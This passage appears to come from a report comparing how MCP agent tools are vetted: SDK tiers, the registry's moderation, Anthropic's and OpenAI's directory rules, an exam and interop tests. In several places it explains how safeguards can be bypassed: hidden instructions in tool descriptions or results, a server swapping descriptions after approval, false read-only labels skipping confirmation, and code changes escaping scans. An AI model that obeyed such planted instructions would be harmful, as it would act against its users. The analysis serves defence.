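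By August the libraries for TypeScript, Python, C#, Go and Rust were in Tier 1, Java and Ruby were in Tier 2, and Swift, PHP and Kotlin were in Tier 3 (Model Context Protocol's *SDKs*). Rust and Ruby had each moved up a tier since the July list. The Tier 1 libraries matter most, because developers were downloading them nearly half a billion times a month by September.

The 80 per cent threshold gives security tests no special weight. If the 79 tests in mcpkit's breakdown counted equally, a library that failed only the 13 security tests would pass 66, or 83.5 per cent, which is enough for Tier 2.

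The grades also depend on maintenance. Tier 1 maintainers must fix critical bugs within seven days, and Tier 2 maintainers within two weeks. Critical bugs include vulnerabilities that score at least 7 on CVSS, a ten-point severity scale. The deadlines apply only to flaws that the maintainers acknowledge. Anthropic did not regard the behaviour OX Security reported as a vulnerability, so the seven-day limit would not have applied to it.

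A library that fails tests continuously for four weeks may drop a tier, but developers can still download it. If a Tier 1 library isn't ready when a new revision is due, the maintainers will document the gap and publish the revision on schedule, according to Model Context Protocol's *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (2026).

A grade applies to the library, so a developer can still build a calendar server carelessly with a Tier 1 library. In September, Carleton (2026) introduced a hosted version of the tests that developers can run on their existing clients and servers. This brings the suite closer to testing products, but developers choose whether to use it.

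### The registry and the stores

The official MCP registry is a public list of servers, meant mainly for other directories to copy. It was still in preview in 2026. To publish under a name, a developer must prove control of the matching GitHub account or web domain, which stops a stranger from listing a server under a well-known company's name. According to Model Context Protocol, the registry leaves security scanning to the sites that host the code and the directories that copy the list.

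The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol registry remove malware, spam, illegal content and servers that don't work. Under the registry's *Moderation Policy*, they will not remove "servers with security vulnerabilities", and users should assume "minimal-to-no moderation".

Anthropic and OpenAI run stricter directories inside their own products. Both make tool labels compulsory, which the specification does not.

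| Subject | MCP specification | MCP registry | Anthropic's directory | OpenAI's directory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool labels | Optional | Not required | Title and applicable labels, such as read-only or destructive | Three labels, each set to true or false |
| Login | Optional, with OAuth recommended for web servers | Not required | OAuth 2.0 if a web server needs a login | None, OAuth or a mixture |
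| Publisher's identity | Not covered | Control of the GitHub account or domain | Verified contact details, but no proof of domain ownership | Verified person or business, and control of the domain |

Both companies regulate the kind of login a server uses, but neither requires every server to have one. OpenAI's submission form can't connect a server that uses a fixed key, and a developer who needs a fixed key must contact the company (OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin*). Many of the servers that Zhou and colleagues scanned used fixed keys, so this rule could push their developers towards OAuth if they want a listing.

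The specification tells clients to assume the cautious values when a label is missing, so a missing label was not dangerous in itself. Compulsory labels mainly save users from needless prompts, and they give reviewers a claim to check. Checking matters because Claude acts on the labels. According to Anthropic's checklist for developers, read-only tools can run without a confirmation for each call, while destructive tools always prompt. If a reviewer misses a false read-only label, a tool that makes changes can therefore run without that confirmation.

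Anthropic rejects any tool that can both read and change data, so that the labels are meaningful. Its policy also bans hidden instructions in tool descriptions. Anthropic says missing labels are the most common problem, causing 30 per cent of rejections.

OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* warn developers that labels do not replace login checks or human confirmation. In a forum post, *Clarification needed on rejection feedback*, a developer quoted a rejection notice saying that a tool's labels did not appear to match its behaviour. The developer asked whether a fourth label, which OpenAI lists as optional, was also required.

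The two companies may also disagree about which tools count as destructive. OpenAI tells developers to mark a tool like `create_note`, which only adds a note, as non-destructive, and this fits the protocol's own definition. Anthropic's checklist calls for the destructive label on tools that "modify or delete data", and creating a note might count as modifying data. A developer who publishes one server in both directories may have to guess which label to use, or send each company different labels.

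Both directories exclude some risky products. Anthropic accepts tools that transfer money only if it has agreed in writing, and OpenAI bans plugins that transfer money. Other rules protect the directory's quality or the company's business. For example, OpenAI wants plugins to offer something that ChatGPT's built-in features do not. It can also remove a plugin at any time without notice, so developers have less protection than in a consortium with voting rules, or even in MCP's proposal process.

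### How closely each company looks

Anthropic scans each submission automatically and by default lists it as a "Community" connector. It may then give "Verified" status to servers that seem especially useful, and reviewers test each tool for this status. Anthropic tells users that verification is not a security audit and that the developer can change the tools afterwards. It conducts ongoing reviews but does not describe a rule for holding back changed tools until they are checked.

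OpenAI requires developers to submit five test cases in which the plugin should work and three in which it should refuse or do nothing. After publication, OpenAI scans the plugin's server daily and compares its tools with the approved versions. A new tool stays unavailable until it passes automatic checks, and a changed tool keeps its old description in the meantime (OpenAI's *Remote MCP server review requirements*).

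This would have disrupted the WhatsApp attack that the NSA described, in which a server replaced a harmless description after the user had approved it. ChatGPT would have kept using the approved description until the new one passed. But OpenAI stores only the descriptions, and the developer still controls the server's code. A tool called `search` could start deleting files without any change to its description or labels, and the daily comparison would find nothing. It would also miss hidden instructions in a tool's results.

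### An exam for people

On 14 September 2026 the Agentic AI Foundation launched its first certification, the Model Context Protocol Associate (MCPA). It is a 120-minute multiple-choice exam, taken online under supervision. Security and governance make up 24 per cent of the exam, the second-largest share after how MCP programs interact (26 per cent), according to the Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Launches MCPA Certification to Validate MCP Expertise*.

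The foundation's exam certifies engineers, not their products, though a buyer could easily misread the announcement, which calls it the first official certification for MCP. Engineers can still publish a server if they fail, and passing doesn't ensure that their servers require a login. The exam might improve defaults indirectly by teaching developers about permissions and risk controls, but the foundation has no results yet to show this.

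### Outside tests of agent products

The OpenID Foundation, which maintains a standard that MCP's login rules draw on, has organised a test of products from different companies. The aim, according to its *Gartner IAM Summit MCP Security Interop* (2026), is to let customers combine products of their choice without losing the products' security properties. The test will take place at the research firm Gartner's conference on identity and access management in December 2026.

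Under the OpenID Foundation's *Call for participation*, a company qualified if its product had worked with one partner's product in a single use case by 16 October, and it could add results until the conference. The tests are useful for checking whether two products' login methods work together. But companies volunteer, choose their partners and can qualify with a single success, so the results will not show how a typical product performs. Participants get publicity and possibly a demonstration slot, and a company that fails loses no certificate.

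No independent body appears to publish pass-or-fail results for individual MCP or A2A products of the kind Matter's ledger holds for certified home devices. A bank comparing two calendar servers therefore has to rely on directory labels, the vendors' statements or its own tests.

### How these checks compare with device certification

| Scheme | Can people use a product without it? | What happens when the product changes? | Who pays? |
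|---|---|---|---|
| Matter certificate | Usually, after a warning | The certificate remains valid, but the maker must certify again to move to a newer version of Matter | The manufacturer, about $20,500 to $24,500 in the first year for one product |
| MCP library grade | Yes | The grade may fall after four weeks of failed tests | The library's maintainers do the work |
| Anthropic's directory | Yes, by entering the server's address | The listing continues, subject to ongoing review | Free for developers |
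| OpenAI's directory | Yes, as a custom connection | New and changed descriptions wait for checks, but code changes take effect at once | OpenAI's submission guides mention no fee |

MCP has no equivalent of Bluetooth's patent condition. Users can still connect to a server that isn't listed in Claude's directory, but the server loses customers. According to Anthropic's *Directory vs custom*, Claude can recommend a listed server during a conversation but never one that users add themselves, and a listing in the MCP registry does not make a server appear in Claude. Losing recommendations could matter to a company selling a calendar service, but hardly to an attacker who sends victims a link. Employers can be stricter, because on Claude's company plans an owner has to add a connector before staff can use it.

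OpenAI's daily scans suit agent tools better than a lifetime certificate would, because a developer can rewrite a tool's description in minutes. Matter laboratories examine devices more thoroughly, but far less often.

Matter's fees discourage small manufacturers from certifying again. Anthropic promises that its directory "is not pay-to-play and never will be", which removes that obstacle for hobbyists. Anthropic therefore pays for every review, which is probably one reason it scans most servers automatically and saves human testing for the ones it considers most useful.

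The Agentic AI Foundation and the MCP and A2A projects do not appear to have published a plan for a product certification mark. MCP already has much of what such a mark would need, including a test suite, a hosted way to run it and a Linux Foundation company that controls the name. But if the mark required only conformance with the July 2026 specification, servers with no login and tools with no labels would qualify. To exclude them, the foundation would need its own entry rules, as Anthropic and OpenAI have for their directories.
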